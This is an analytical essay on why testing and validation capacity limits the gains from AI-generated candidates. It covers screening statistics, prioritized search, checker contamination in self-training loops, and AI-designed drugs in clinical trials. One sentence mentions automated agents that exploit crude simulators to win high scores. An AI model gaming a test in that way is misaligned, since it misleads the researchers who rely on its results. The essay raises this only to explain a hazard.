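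Besides shortening the queue, a cap can raise throughput if managing the queue uses up capacity. Little calls this queue-related overhead. In a load test of a computer server, response times rose gently at first, but at around 18 requests a second the server began to fail because keeping track of its queue took up so much capacity. A human reviewer may face similar overhead when old code changes no longer fit the current program and need reworking before anyone can check them. But a cap that is too tight lowers throughput. At 9.5 arrivals a day, a reviewer who turns away every item that arrives during another review finishes only 4.9 a day, because no item is waiting when a review ends. With room for 20 items, the reviewer finishes 9.2 a day.

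Priority rules determine which items wait longest. Suppose a fifth of the 9.5 daily items are urgent and go to the front of the queue, but don't interrupt a review already under way. Their average time in review falls from two days to about 0.2, while the average for ordinary items rises to about 2.4. The overall average remains two days, as it would under any ordering that ignores how long each review will take, provided the reviewer never sits idle while items are waiting.

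Taking the quickest reviews first lowers the average completion time. Suppose one item needs an hour of review and another needs nine. If the reviewer does the short one first, they finish after 1 and 10 hours, an average of 5.5 hours. In the opposite order they finish after 9 and 10 hours, an average of 9.5. The reviewer does ten hours of work either way, and a steady supply of short items can keep a long one waiting almost indefinitely.

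No ordering rule can make up for a lack of capacity. If reviewers can handle 10 items a day and 12 arrive, three of them urgent, the urgent ones get through quickly, but that leaves only seven reviews for the other nine. The backlog then consists almost entirely of ordinary items, and the lowest-ranked ones may never be reviewed.

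## More candidates, better candidates and better tests

The queues in the previous section treat every item alike, but a laboratory that can test only 500 molecules a year needs to know which 500 to test. The second premise of the argument is that the new candidates are not enough better than the old ones to need less checking. Whether that holds depends on what people mean by AI speeding up discovery. AI might produce more candidates of the same quality, better candidates, or better tests for telling good candidates from bad. If checking is the bottleneck, extra candidates of the same quality help least.

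### More candidates

Suppose one molecule in 1,000 would make a useful drug, and a first laboratory test passes 90% of the good molecules and 5% of the bad ones. A chemist who tests 100,000 molecules starts with 100 good ones and 99,900 bad ones. The test passes 90 of the good ones and 4,995 of the bad ones, so only 90 of the 5,085 passes, or about 1.8%, are good. Most of the passes are bad because the 5% error rate applies to so many bad molecules.

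Suppose also that animal studies come next and can take 500 molecules a year. The table shows how different improvements to the first step would affect these studies.

| Change | Molecules that pass | Good ones among them | Good ones in 500 animal studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,085 | 90 (1.8%) | 9 |
| Ten times as many molecules | 50,850 | 900 (1.8%) | 9 |
| Test passes every good molecule | 5,095 | 100 (2.0%) | 10 |
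| Test passes only 0.5% of bad molecules | 590 | 90 (15%) | 76 |
| One molecule in 100 is good | 5,850 | 900 (15%) | 77 |

Testing ten times as many molecules adds more than 45,000 passes to the backlog without raising the yield of the animal studies. Cutting false passes by 90% raises that yield more than eightfold, with no additional molecules or animal studies. A generator whose molecules are ten times as likely to be good has the same effect. Catching the last 10% of good molecules makes hardly any difference, because when good candidates are rare, a test is useful mainly for rejecting bad ones.

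### Errors across several tests

Drug research puts candidates through a series of tests, and Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, show how their errors compound. They follow the ratio of good candidates to bad ones, which changes at each test as follows:

ratio after = ratio before × (share of good ones passed ÷ share of bad ones passed)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 999, and the test multiplies it by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which gives about 1 to 56. A second test with the same error rates would multiply it by 18 again, and 24% of the survivors would be good. A third would raise that to 85%, but the three tests together would discard 27% of the good molecules.

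This works only if each later test catches mistakes that the earlier ones missed. If a second test wrongly passes the same molecules as the first, it will leave the ratio unchanged. Scannell and Bosley find that a second test can even make the selection worse if its scores agree closely with the first test's but predict the final outcome poorly. A high score on the second test then suggests that the molecule did well on the first because of something the two tests share, such as a quirk of the cells they use.

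Organisations can easily miss this problem because they usually judge a test by whether the candidates that pass it also pass the next one. Molecules that work in a dish may work quite reliably in mice. But if results in mice are poor predictors of results in patients, the two tests can give consistent results without raising the share of useful drugs.

### What a better test is worth

Most tests return a score, and the laboratory decides how high a candidate must score to go forward. Extra candidates let the laboratory raise that cutoff, which the pass-or-fail example leaves out. A laboratory that wants one molecule can accept only the top thousandth if it screens 1,000 candidates, or the top ten-thousandth if it screens 10,000.

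Scannell and Bosley model this by giving every candidate a test score and a true value, both normally distributed. The correlation between them is the test's *predictive validity*. At a validity of 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is no better than choosing at random. A candidate counts as good if its true value exceeds a threshold, such as the standard for regulatory approval.

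Suppose one molecule in 100 is good and the laboratory advances the top thousandth. In this model, with a test of validity 0.5, about 23% of the molecules it advances are good. Screening ten times as many molecules and advancing only the top ten-thousandth would raise that to 35%. Improving the test's validity from 0.5 to 0.6 would have the same effect with the original number of molecules.

Scannell and Bosley report that over much of the range they examined, a 0.1 gain in validity improves the selection more than screening ten times as many candidates, and in some cases it can offset a hundredfold change in that number. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference too small to notice, whereas everyone would notice a tenfold increase in speed. In the example above, a laboratory that replaced a test of validity 0.6 with a simulation that was ten times faster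 but had a validity of 0.5 would be no better off.

Screening more candidates helps least when the test is poor. At a validity of 0.1, selecting the top ten-thousandth of molecules instead of the top thousandth raises the share of good ones only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise improving a test's validity before its speed. Speed matters more when the test is already good and good candidates are extremely rare. If only one molecule in 100,000 were good, screening ten times as many molecules in the example would help more than the 0.1 gain in validity.

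Adding tests is a poor substitute for having a valid one. In another of their calculations, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test advances the top tenth. The table shows how many candidates a laboratory must screen for each good one it finds.

| Tests | Correlation among the tests and with the outcome | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 |
| Two | 0.7 | 33 |
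| Three | 0.6 | 70 |

The single good test also leaves fewer bad candidates among those selected.

These results depend on the model. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got similar results in many cases but different ones in some. They also confine their conclusions to the early stages of research, where few candidates are good and few go forward. The numbers are different when most candidates are good, as they may be late in clinical development.

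Real cases support this, though none is a clean experiment. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, compares two eras of the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and had less success. The early researchers may also have had easier drugs left to find, so we can't attribute all of their success to the test. Hepatitis C is a more direct case. Research on drugs that attack the virus itself was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells. This gave them a way to test drugs, and effective ones followed.

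Validity is hard to measure because only candidates with high scores ever reach patients, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Estimates based only on the candidates that advance are misleading. If a test has a true validity of 0.5 and only its top tenth go forward, the correlation among those candidates is about 0.23. Scannell and colleagues add that it would take hundreds of candidates to distinguish a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence, even though the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters human trials. Speed is easy to measure and report, which probably biases organisations towards fast tests. A claim that AI has improved a test therefore needs evidence from outcomes, which can take years to arrive.

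### Picking the best of many

Often a team wants only the single best candidate: one catalyst, one design, one draft. If it tests N candidates and takes the one with the highest score, then in the same normal model

expected quality of the pick = validity × expected highest score among N

with both quality and scores in standard deviations above the average. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. At a validity of 0.5, half of that lead reflects real quality and the other half is luck, so the pick is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate.

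| Validity | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| 0.77 | 1.93 | 2.50 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.92 | 3.47 |

At a validity of 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected quality of the pick from 1.25 to 1.93. A test with a validity of 0.77 reaches 1.93 with 100 candidates, and a perfect test would need only 23. This is because expected quality rises in direct proportion to validity, while the expected highest score rises slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

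N is the number of candidates the team tests, not the number it generates. If each test takes a technician a day, an AI system that proposes 10,000 catalysts doesn't change N. Making candidates easier to generate raises N only where they are also easy to test.

A larger N can even make the pick worse if a few candidates fool the test completely. Suppose that one molecule in 10,000 is fluorescent and gets a top reading however good it is, and that such molecules are on average no better than any others. Among 100 molecules, the chance of finding at least one is only 1%, so the expected quality of the pick falls from 1.25 to 1.24. Among 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one is present and gets picked, and the expected quality falls from 1.93 to 0.71. AI systems that search for high scores, like the automated agents that exploit crude simulators, could make such candidates more common.

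Improving the candidates avoids the slow returns of testing more of them. If a generator raises the average quality of its candidates by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the best of 100 improves from 1.25 to 1.93, the same gain as testing 10,000 of the original candidates.

### Better candidates

One way to get better candidates is to predict which ones will succeed and test those first. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, analyse this as a *prioritized search*. A firm is looking for one success among a huge number of possible combinations, such as molecules built from a set of parts. A predictive model, which might be an AI system or a chemist's intuition, gives each combination a chance of success. Each test costs the same, and every success is worth the same. The firm's best strategy is then simple:

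1. Rank the candidates by their predicted chance of success.
2. Test them in that order for as long as the chance of success is at least the cost of a test, measured as a share of what a success is worth.
3. Stop at the first success.

Suppose the firm has 20 candidates, of which two on average would succeed. With no way to tell them apart, it gives each a 10% chance. A better model identifies four candidates with a 40% chance each and gives the other 16 only 2.5% each. The expected number of good candidates is still two, but the firm now has a much better idea of which ones they are.

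If a test costs 5% of the value of a success, the firm without the better model is willing to test all 20 candidates. It expects to run 8.8 tests and has an 88% chance of finding a success. The firm with the better model tests at most the four favourites. Each of the others has only a 2.5% chance of success, so the expected value of testing it is less than the cost. This firm expects to run 2.2 tests, about three-quarters fewer, and still has an 87% chance of finding a success.

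Now suppose a test costs 20% of the value of a success. Without the better model, no candidate is worth testing, so the firm abandons the project. With it, the four favourites are worth testing, and the expected number of tests rises from zero to 2.2. Better prediction saves tests on projects that were already worthwhile, but it also makes new projects worthwhile, so the total demand for testing can fall or rise.

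Better candidates help a laboratory that is already fully busy as they helped the magazine's test kitchen, by yielding more successes from the same number of tests. The gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%. Better candidates can multiply a laboratory's successes by at most ten if one test in ten succeeds now, and by at most two if half do.

The result also depends on the predictions being right. Suppose the four candidates the model ranks highest are no better than the other 16, and each of the 20 has a 10% chance of success. If the firm stops after testing those four, its chance of finding a success is 34%, instead of the 88% it would have had by testing all 20. A predictive model is, in effect, a very cheap test that a firm applies to every candidate, so everything Scannell and Bosley found about validity applies to it too. The 2023 model also assumes that the real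 test never passes a bad candidate, which is optimistic for most laboratory work.

Only results from real laboratories can show that AI predictions have raised success rates in practice. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported large gains from AI in a company's materials research, but it is not evidence because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

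Two extensions of the model complicate the ranking. If successes differ in value, a firm should often try long shots first. When two candidates have the same expected value, the firm should start with the one that has a smaller chance of a larger prize, because a success ends the search at a high value and a failure still leaves the safer candidate to try. If the result would improve its later predictions, a firm may also test a candidate that will probably fail. A laboratory that judged its AI system only by its immediate success rate could therefore undervalue some of the most useful tests because they looked like failures.

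Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and testing are complements. Better predictions make each test more valuable, which gives firms a reason to build more testing capacity, and more testing makes it worthwhile to improve the predictions. They warn that this cycle may not start without public investment, partly because data from failed tests often stays in private notebooks. In the later *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into four stages (choosing questions, forming ideas, designing candidates and testing them) and expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back the gains from AI, possibly for a long time. But their formula implies larger gains than they forecast, because it multiplies the productivities of the four stages. A tenfold improvement in design would therefore raise output tenfold however slow the testing was, whereas under the smallest-capacity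 rule it might add nothing.

### Testing one at a time or side by side

The agricultural station in the previous section could get a success sooner by testing varieties side by side, but it needed more plots. A firm that tests one candidate at a time can stop at its first success and skip the remaining tests. The 2023 model shows when each approach is worthwhile.

In the earlier example, there are 20 candidates, each with a 10% chance of success, and each test costs 5% of the value of a success. A firm that tests side by side has to decide in advance how many to include. The eighth candidate matters only if it succeeds and the first seven all fail, which has a 4.8% chance. Including it would therefore add 4.8% of the value of a success on average, slightly less than the test costs. So the firm tests seven, with a 52% chance of at least one success. If it tested one at a time, it would continue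 until one succeeded or all 20 had failed, with an 88% chance of a success. Its expected profit after paying for the tests would be 44% of the value of a success, compared with 17% for testing side by side.

These figures don't account for delay. If each test takes a year, the firm testing one at a time waits almost nine years on average for its search to end, while the firm running its tests side by side waits one. If money received a year later is worth 10% less, testing one at a time is still more profitable as long as each test takes less than about two and a quarter years. For longer tests, running them side by side is more profitable.

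Agrawal and colleagues point out that a firm gains more from faster tests if it runs them one at a time, because it waits for each test in turn. Firms that test in sequence therefore have more reason to invest in speed, and firms with fast tests have more reason to test in sequence. As a result, running slow tests in parallel and running fast tests in sequence are both stable ways of working. A firm can get stuck with slow parallel tests even if fast sequential ones would be more profitable, because it has to change its equipment and organisation together.

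Fast sequential testing suits AI particularly well because each result can improve the next prediction. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot runs it, and the system updates its predictions before proposing another. Agrawal and colleagues see materials science as a likely use, provided the tests give quick feedback. Steps that take a fixed time, such as a growing season or a year of patient follow-up, allow far fewer rounds of testing. Better prediction can still improve the choice of what to plant or which drug to try, but researchers will have to test many of their candidates at the same time.

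### When mistakes feed back into generation

Some developers train each new version of an AI system on the candidates that the previous version proposed and a checker accepted. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study this loop mathematically and find that a checker that is accurate enough at the start may not remain so.

The reason is the same arithmetic as in the molecule example, except that here the system's own progress makes good candidates rarer. Among newly accepted results,

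invalid ones per genuine discovery ≈ (share of invalid output × false-pass rate) ÷ (share of new, valid output × true-pass rate)

Suppose that out of every 1,000 results the system produces, 100 are valid and new, 500 are invalid, and the rest repeat earlier discoveries. The checker accepts 90% of the valid results and 1% of the invalid ones. It adds 90 new valid results and 5 invalid ones, so about 5% of the additions are invalid. Later, once the system has found most of the easy results, only one in 1,000 is valid and new. If 500 are still invalid, the checker adds an average of 0.9 new valid results for every 5 invalid ones, so about 85% of the additions are invalid, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

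Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep mistakes below 10% of the additions, the checker in this example could pass up to 2% of invalid results at first but only 0.02% later, so it has to become a hundred times stricter as discoveries become harder to find. A generator that produced fewer invalid results as it improved would relax this requirement, and so would an expert who steered it towards unexplored problems. If such guidance doubled the share of output that was valid and new, the checker could pass twice the share of invalid results.

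Retraining can make the errors worse. If the next version is trained to produce more of whatever the checker accepted, it will also produce more results like the accepted mistakes. In their model, the same process can suppress discoveries not yet made, because results accepted early keep becoming more probable and everything else less so. Tying each new version to a fixed starting model limits how far the system narrows, but it doesn't remove mistakes already in the collection.

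The trap doesn't arise if the checker never passes an invalid result, as is nearly true of software that checks formal proofs. Even then, additional candidates bring diminishing returns because more and more of them repeat earlier discoveries. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that some valid results are much easier to reach than others, with the probability of producing the nth easiest proportional to 1/n^α, where α is greater than one. The number of candidates needed for D distinct discoveries is then proportional to D^α. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries require a hundred times as many candidates, or ten times as many per discovery on average. The closer α is to one, the more slowly the number per discovery rises, so how much a field gains from generating more candidates depends on how evenly the probability is spread across its undiscovered results.

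## Drug discovery: faster design, the same trials

Drug companies must test a medicine in people before they can sell it. The cost of making and screening molecules had also collapsed once already, before the current wave of AI. The industry's record therefore gives some idea of how faster design affects the number of new drugs and the time each one takes to develop.

### From target to approval

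A drug project starts with a *target*, usually a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve it. *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026) estimates that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years or more and costs $2.6 billion on average. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, most often because they don't work well enough in patients.

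The table breaks this down by stage. The costs, the Phase II success rate and the time for early work come from an essay on AI and drug investment by Santoro (2026). The Phase I success rate comes from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review.

| Stage | Question | Typical time or cost | Share that pass | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | Does a molecule act on the target? | 4–6 years before AI | Very few molecules | Mostly capacity: chemists, assays, computing |
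| Phase I | Is it safe in a small group? | $4 million | 40–65% | Mostly capacity, plus a fixed observation period |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | $13 million | About 40% | Recruitment, plus a fixed treatment period |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group? | $20 million, often far more | 25–50%, including approval | Recruitment, plus a fixed treatment period |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Months | (included above) | Reviewers' time |

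The Phase III range is an inference. Santoro reports that 5–10% of drugs entering trials have historically reached the market. If half pass Phase I and 40% of those pass Phase II, a quarter to a half of the drugs that remain must pass Phase III and be approved.

Adding capacity to a human trial can shorten recruitment but not treatment. Suppose a trial takes 18 months to recruit everyone and treats each patient for a year, so the last patient finishes after 30 months. Twice as many hospitals would cut recruitment to nine months and the whole trial to 21, but no number of hospitals could bring it below 12.

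The average trial costs add up to much less than $2.6 billion. At the more favourable of these success rates, a company that starts ten drugs in Phase I runs five Phase II trials and two Phase III trials to get one approval. With one trial per drug in each phase, that costs 10 × $4 million + 5 × $13 million + 2 × $20 million = $145 million. In practice, companies also pay for early research, repeat trials and much larger Phase III trials, and their investors wait years for a return.

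Published estimates differ widely for the same reasons. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases of a cancer drug, counting failures and the cost of capital, with a less than 5% chance of passing all three. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects the $2.6 billion figure altogether. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a vendor's survey of the field, the charity points to non-profit developers that have produced medicines for between $50 million and $186 million, the higher figure including failures. A claim that AI will save a given percentage of a drug's cost means little unless the reader knows which of these costs it refers to.

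AI has mainly shortened the first stage. Santoro gives the example of Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules. The company reports going from a target to a candidate ready for its first safety tests in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that AI typically cuts the time needed to identify targets and find promising molecules by 30–70%.

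Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup from faster early work. If a drug takes 12.5 years to develop, five of them for early work, cutting those five years to 1.5 reduces the total to nine. The drug arrives 3.5 years sooner, and development is about 1.4 times faster. For someone with a progressive disease, 3.5 years could be decisive. But the number of new drugs per year rises in the long run only if companies run more trials or a larger share of trials succeed.

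### The last time candidates became cheap

In the 1980s and 1990s chemists learned to make molecules in large numbers through combinatorial chemistry, which joins building blocks in every possible arrangement, so 20 choices at each of three positions give 8,000 molecules. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that the method let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of screening these collections against target proteins has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Chemists can design molecules to fit a protein more easily if they know its three-dimensional structure, and working that out by X-ray crystallography now takes less than a thousandth of the labour it did 50 years ago.

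The inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold increase. People in the industry call this Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

If screening was never the bottleneck, the smallest-capacity rule explains why cheaper screening might add little, but not why costs rose. Speeding up a stage with spare capacity should leave the cost of a drug about the same or slightly lower. The rise also began decades before combinatorial chemistry, so the new methods can't have started it. Scannell and Bosley conclude that either powerful "headwinds" outweighed the technical gains or many of the gains were illusory.

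Regulation is an obvious possible cause. If regulators ask for more patients or longer follow-up, every trial costs more, and some drugs that would once have passed now fail. Successful older drugs have a similar effect. A new treatment for high blood pressure, for example, has to compete with cheap pills that already work. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug testing, stricter regulation and stronger competition both raise the standard that molecules must meet. In the earlier example, where one molecule in 100 was good and the test had a validity of 0.5, about 23% of the molecules that advanced were good. If the standard rises until only one in 1,000 is good enough, that share falls to about 5% with the same test and cutoff.

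The remaining targets may also be harder. Companies had good reason to start with well-understood diseases and proteins that drugs could easily reach, and each success left harder problems.

Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that laboratory models of disease got worse on average. A model that predicts human results well tends to lead to good treatments, after which researchers have little reason to keep using it. They move on to diseases without effective drugs, whose models often predict poorly. On this view, companies had less use for their most predictive models just as they learned to run tests faster. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that the industry relied too much on tests on isolated molecules, which are quick to run but may reveal little about how a whole patient will respond.

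These explanations are hard to separate because harder targets, a higher standard and weaker models would each make drugs fail in trials more often than they did in the 1970s, and several causes could easily have operated at once. Nobody knows how much a drug would cost today without combinatorial chemistry. But the episode shows that a huge increase in candidates can coincide with a steep fall in productivity. Whether the same happens with AI depends partly on whether it produces better candidates as well as more of them, and the first trial results offer some evidence on that.

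### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the most widely cited count of drugs from companies built around AI. They found 75 that had entered human trials since 2015. *Redefining drug discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that 24 of these had completed Phase I by the end of 2023 and that 21 had succeeded. That is 88%, compared with a historical 40–65%. Jayatunga and colleagues counted only ten that had completed Phase II. Four of them had succeeded, about the same 40% rate as other drugs.

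*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) gives the usual interpretation. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase II also tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target has little to do with the disease.

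This interpretation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. A 95% confidence interval for the Phase I success rate runs from 68% to 97%, just above the historical range. For Phase II it runs from 12% to 74%. If AI had raised the true Phase II success rate to 60%, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing four or fewer successes in ten trials. The data therefore don't show that AI improves Phase II success, but they can't rule it out.

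The Phase I result may also overstate AI's contribution. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely however the molecule is designed. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the outcome data came from the companies themselves. Companies also call a drug "AI-discovered" whether AI only supplied the first lead or helped design it throughout.

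"Success" in Phase I can mean that a drug was safe or that it moved on to Phase II. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug from the British company Exscientia, succeeded only in the first sense. Its developers dropped it despite a good safety record in Phase I, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts.

Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) cites a count of 117 drugs presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026, but the count is little evidence of success rates until more of the drugs finish Phase II. Khairil and colleagues put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs at 8–12%, the same as for other drugs. Santoro reports a more optimistic projection from the Boston Consulting Group, in which the chance of reaching the market roughly doubles, from 5–10% to 9–18%. It assumes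 that the Phase I gain is real and that the drugs then do as well as others in Phase III.

Even if the gain is real, its value depends on whether companies can run more Phase II trials. Suppose AI raises Phase I success from 50% to 85% and changes nothing else. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 85 instead of 50 go on to Phase II, and 34 instead of 20 pass Phase II. The 35 extra Phase II trials cost about $455 million at the average price. A company that can afford only 50 Phase II trials still gets 20 successes, but it needs 59 Phase I trials instead of 100 to supply the drugs. That saves about $165 million, or 11% of what it would have spent on the three phases. If AI instead raised Phase II success from 40% to 60%, the same 50 trials would yield 30 successes.

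### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Two drugs show how far AI-assisted design had come by late 2026. Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. It is the more ambitious of the two because AI helped choose its target, a protein called TNIK, as well as design the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that patients on 60 mg a day in a small Phase II trial could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start. Patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

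That trial had 71 patients. Stańczak and Niazi point out that its primary goal was to test safety and tolerability, so the improvement in breathing is an encouraging secondary result and doesn't establish that the drug works. The Phase III trial should give a much better answer, with a planned 320 patients treated for 52 weeks at 47 Chinese hospitals. The first patient took a dose on 9 September 2026.

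The trial's main measure is the annual rate at which patients lose lung capacity, so it more or less requires a year of treatment. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if things go well. That would mean approval in late 2029 at the earliest, and the period from Phase III to approval would be at least twice as long as the 18 months the company reports for early design. Each patient's treatment takes only one of those years. Recruitment, analysis and regulatory review take up the rest, and more capacity for these steps could shorten them.

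Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to the market. In June 2026 its Japanese owner, Takeda, announced the results of a Phase III trial against Sotyktu, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. In September the FDA accepted Takeda's application under priority review, and it aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The application is based on results from nearly 3,000 patients. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

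Psoriasis trials can produce their main results in 16 weeks because skin clears quickly and visibly, but lung capacity declines so slowly that researchers measure it over a year in the rentosertib trial. The time a trial needs therefore depends on the disease, and AI-designed drugs will probably arrive sooner for conditions that respond quickly. Even so, Takeda followed patients for up to 52 weeks to see whether the improvement lasted, and it submitted data from a separate long-term safety study.

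Whether AI designed zasocitinib is disputed. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to work by Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger that began around 2016 and relied on free energy perturbation, a physics-based calculation of how strongly a molecule binds to its target. Bristol Myers Squibb had confirmed the value of that target, a protein called TYK2, with Sotyktu, which was approved in 2022. FDA approval of zasocitinib would therefore be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but little evidence about whether AI can find new targets, which rentosertib tests more directly. IntuitionLabs notes that GB-0895, an antibody that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, entered Phase III in December 2025, although Insilico claims the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI for rentosertib.

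No AI-designed drug appears to have won FDA approval by October 2026. IntuitionLabs reached that conclusion in its survey, and the two companies' announcements are consistent with it, since one drug is awaiting a decision and the other has just started Phase III. Khairil and colleagues write that a limited number of "AI-assisted" drugs have been approved, which may also be true. The FDA's approval records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them, so the count depends on how much AI help a drug needs to qualify.

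Several other AI programmes have failed or stalled. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its lead programme in 2025 when early signs of a benefit did not hold up. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists setbacks at BenevolentAI and Exscientia. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data on the same target suggested that the approach had limited effect. Better molecules may not be enough in such cases, since the competitor's result ended the project regardless of how well Exscientia had designed its own molecule.

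### More trials or better drugs to test

There are two main ways to get more drugs out of the trial system:

successful drugs per year ≈ drugs tested per year × share that succeed

The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo argues for "clinical trial abundance", reforms that would make human trials cheaper, faster and more numerous. Santoro focuses on raising the share of candidates that succeed. He thinks investors have crowded into designing molecules, which was already the cheap part, and would rather see AI used to choose targets, predict which patients will respond and design better trials.

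If good candidates are waiting, running more trials would produce more successes. A budget of $650 million pays for 50 average Phase II trials, or for 100 if reform halves the price. At a 40% success rate, successes would rise from 20 to 40. The gain would probably be smaller because companies already try to test their most promising drugs first. If the additional 50 trials succeeded only 30% of the time, the total would be 35. Cheap design strengthens the case for more trials by providing more drugs worth testing.

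More trials could also help address poor disease models. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the supply of valid models is the main limit on the industry's productivity. Patients are the most relevant test of a drug, so small early trials could show which laboratory models are reliable. These trials could even include some drugs that score poorly in the laboratory, to show how often useful drugs get low scores. A company would need a good reason to pay for including them, and an ethics committee would need one to approve it.

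Better selection of patients can save a lot of trial capacity. Suppose a drug helps 30% of patients with a disease and does nothing for the others. The average effect in a trial is then only 30% of the effect in those who benefit. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect, so a test that identified exactly the right patients would shrink a 1,000-patient trial to 90. Researchers would have to screen about 300 people to find them. Even an imperfect test that raised the share of responders from 30% to 60% would reduce the trial to 250 patients. But regulators also need to know about side effects, and rare ones may show up only in large groups, so companies can't always shrink trials this much.

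There is still little evidence that AI can choose better targets. IntuitionLabs reports that only 24 of the more than 6,000 drugs in clinical development had targets that AI discovered. Rentosertib is one of the most advanced, but a single Phase III result, good or bad, won't establish a success rate. Santoro himself treats the question as open. Chemistry has well-understood rules and large datasets, while the causes of many diseases are only partly known and the data on them are sparse and noisy.

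Whether to spend the next dollar on better models or more trials depends largely on whether existing data are enough to predict which drugs will work. If they are, better models could improve success rates without many more human experiments. Otherwise, researchers have to collect the missing data from patients, and trials are one of the main ways to do it. Gains from the two approaches also multiply. Doubling the number of Phase II trials and raising their success rate from 40% to 60% would triple the number of successes, as long as the additional drugs were as good as the rest.

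Neither approach shortens the year of treatment that each patient in the rentosertib trial must complete. Only an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the final result could do that. If lung capacity at 12 weeks predicted the decline over a year, later trials of similar drugs might finish 40 weeks sooner. Researchers first have to follow patients for the full 52 weeks to find out whether it does.

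## Software: more code, fewer extra releases

A programmer can write a software change in the morning and users can have it by evening, with no step as slow as a year-long drug trial. If faster generation leads to more finished output anywhere, it should do so here. Programmers' systems also record every stage of the work, so researchers can see how much of a gain in writing code carries through to the finished product.

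### From code to release

Programmers keep a program's code in a *repository*, a shared store that records every change. A developer works on a copy and saves related edits together as a *commit*. When the work is ready, the developer opens a *pull request*, asking colleagues to review the change. They may ask for revisions, reject it or approve it. Once they approve it, someone *merges* it into the main code. The team periodically packages the main code as a numbered *release* for users to install. A pull request is a candidate, and colleagues review it by reading it. Automated tests and everyday use are forms of validation.

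AI tools have taken on more of this work. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread in early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents followed a few months later. A developer gives one a task and gets back a complete pull request.

### Gains from commits to releases

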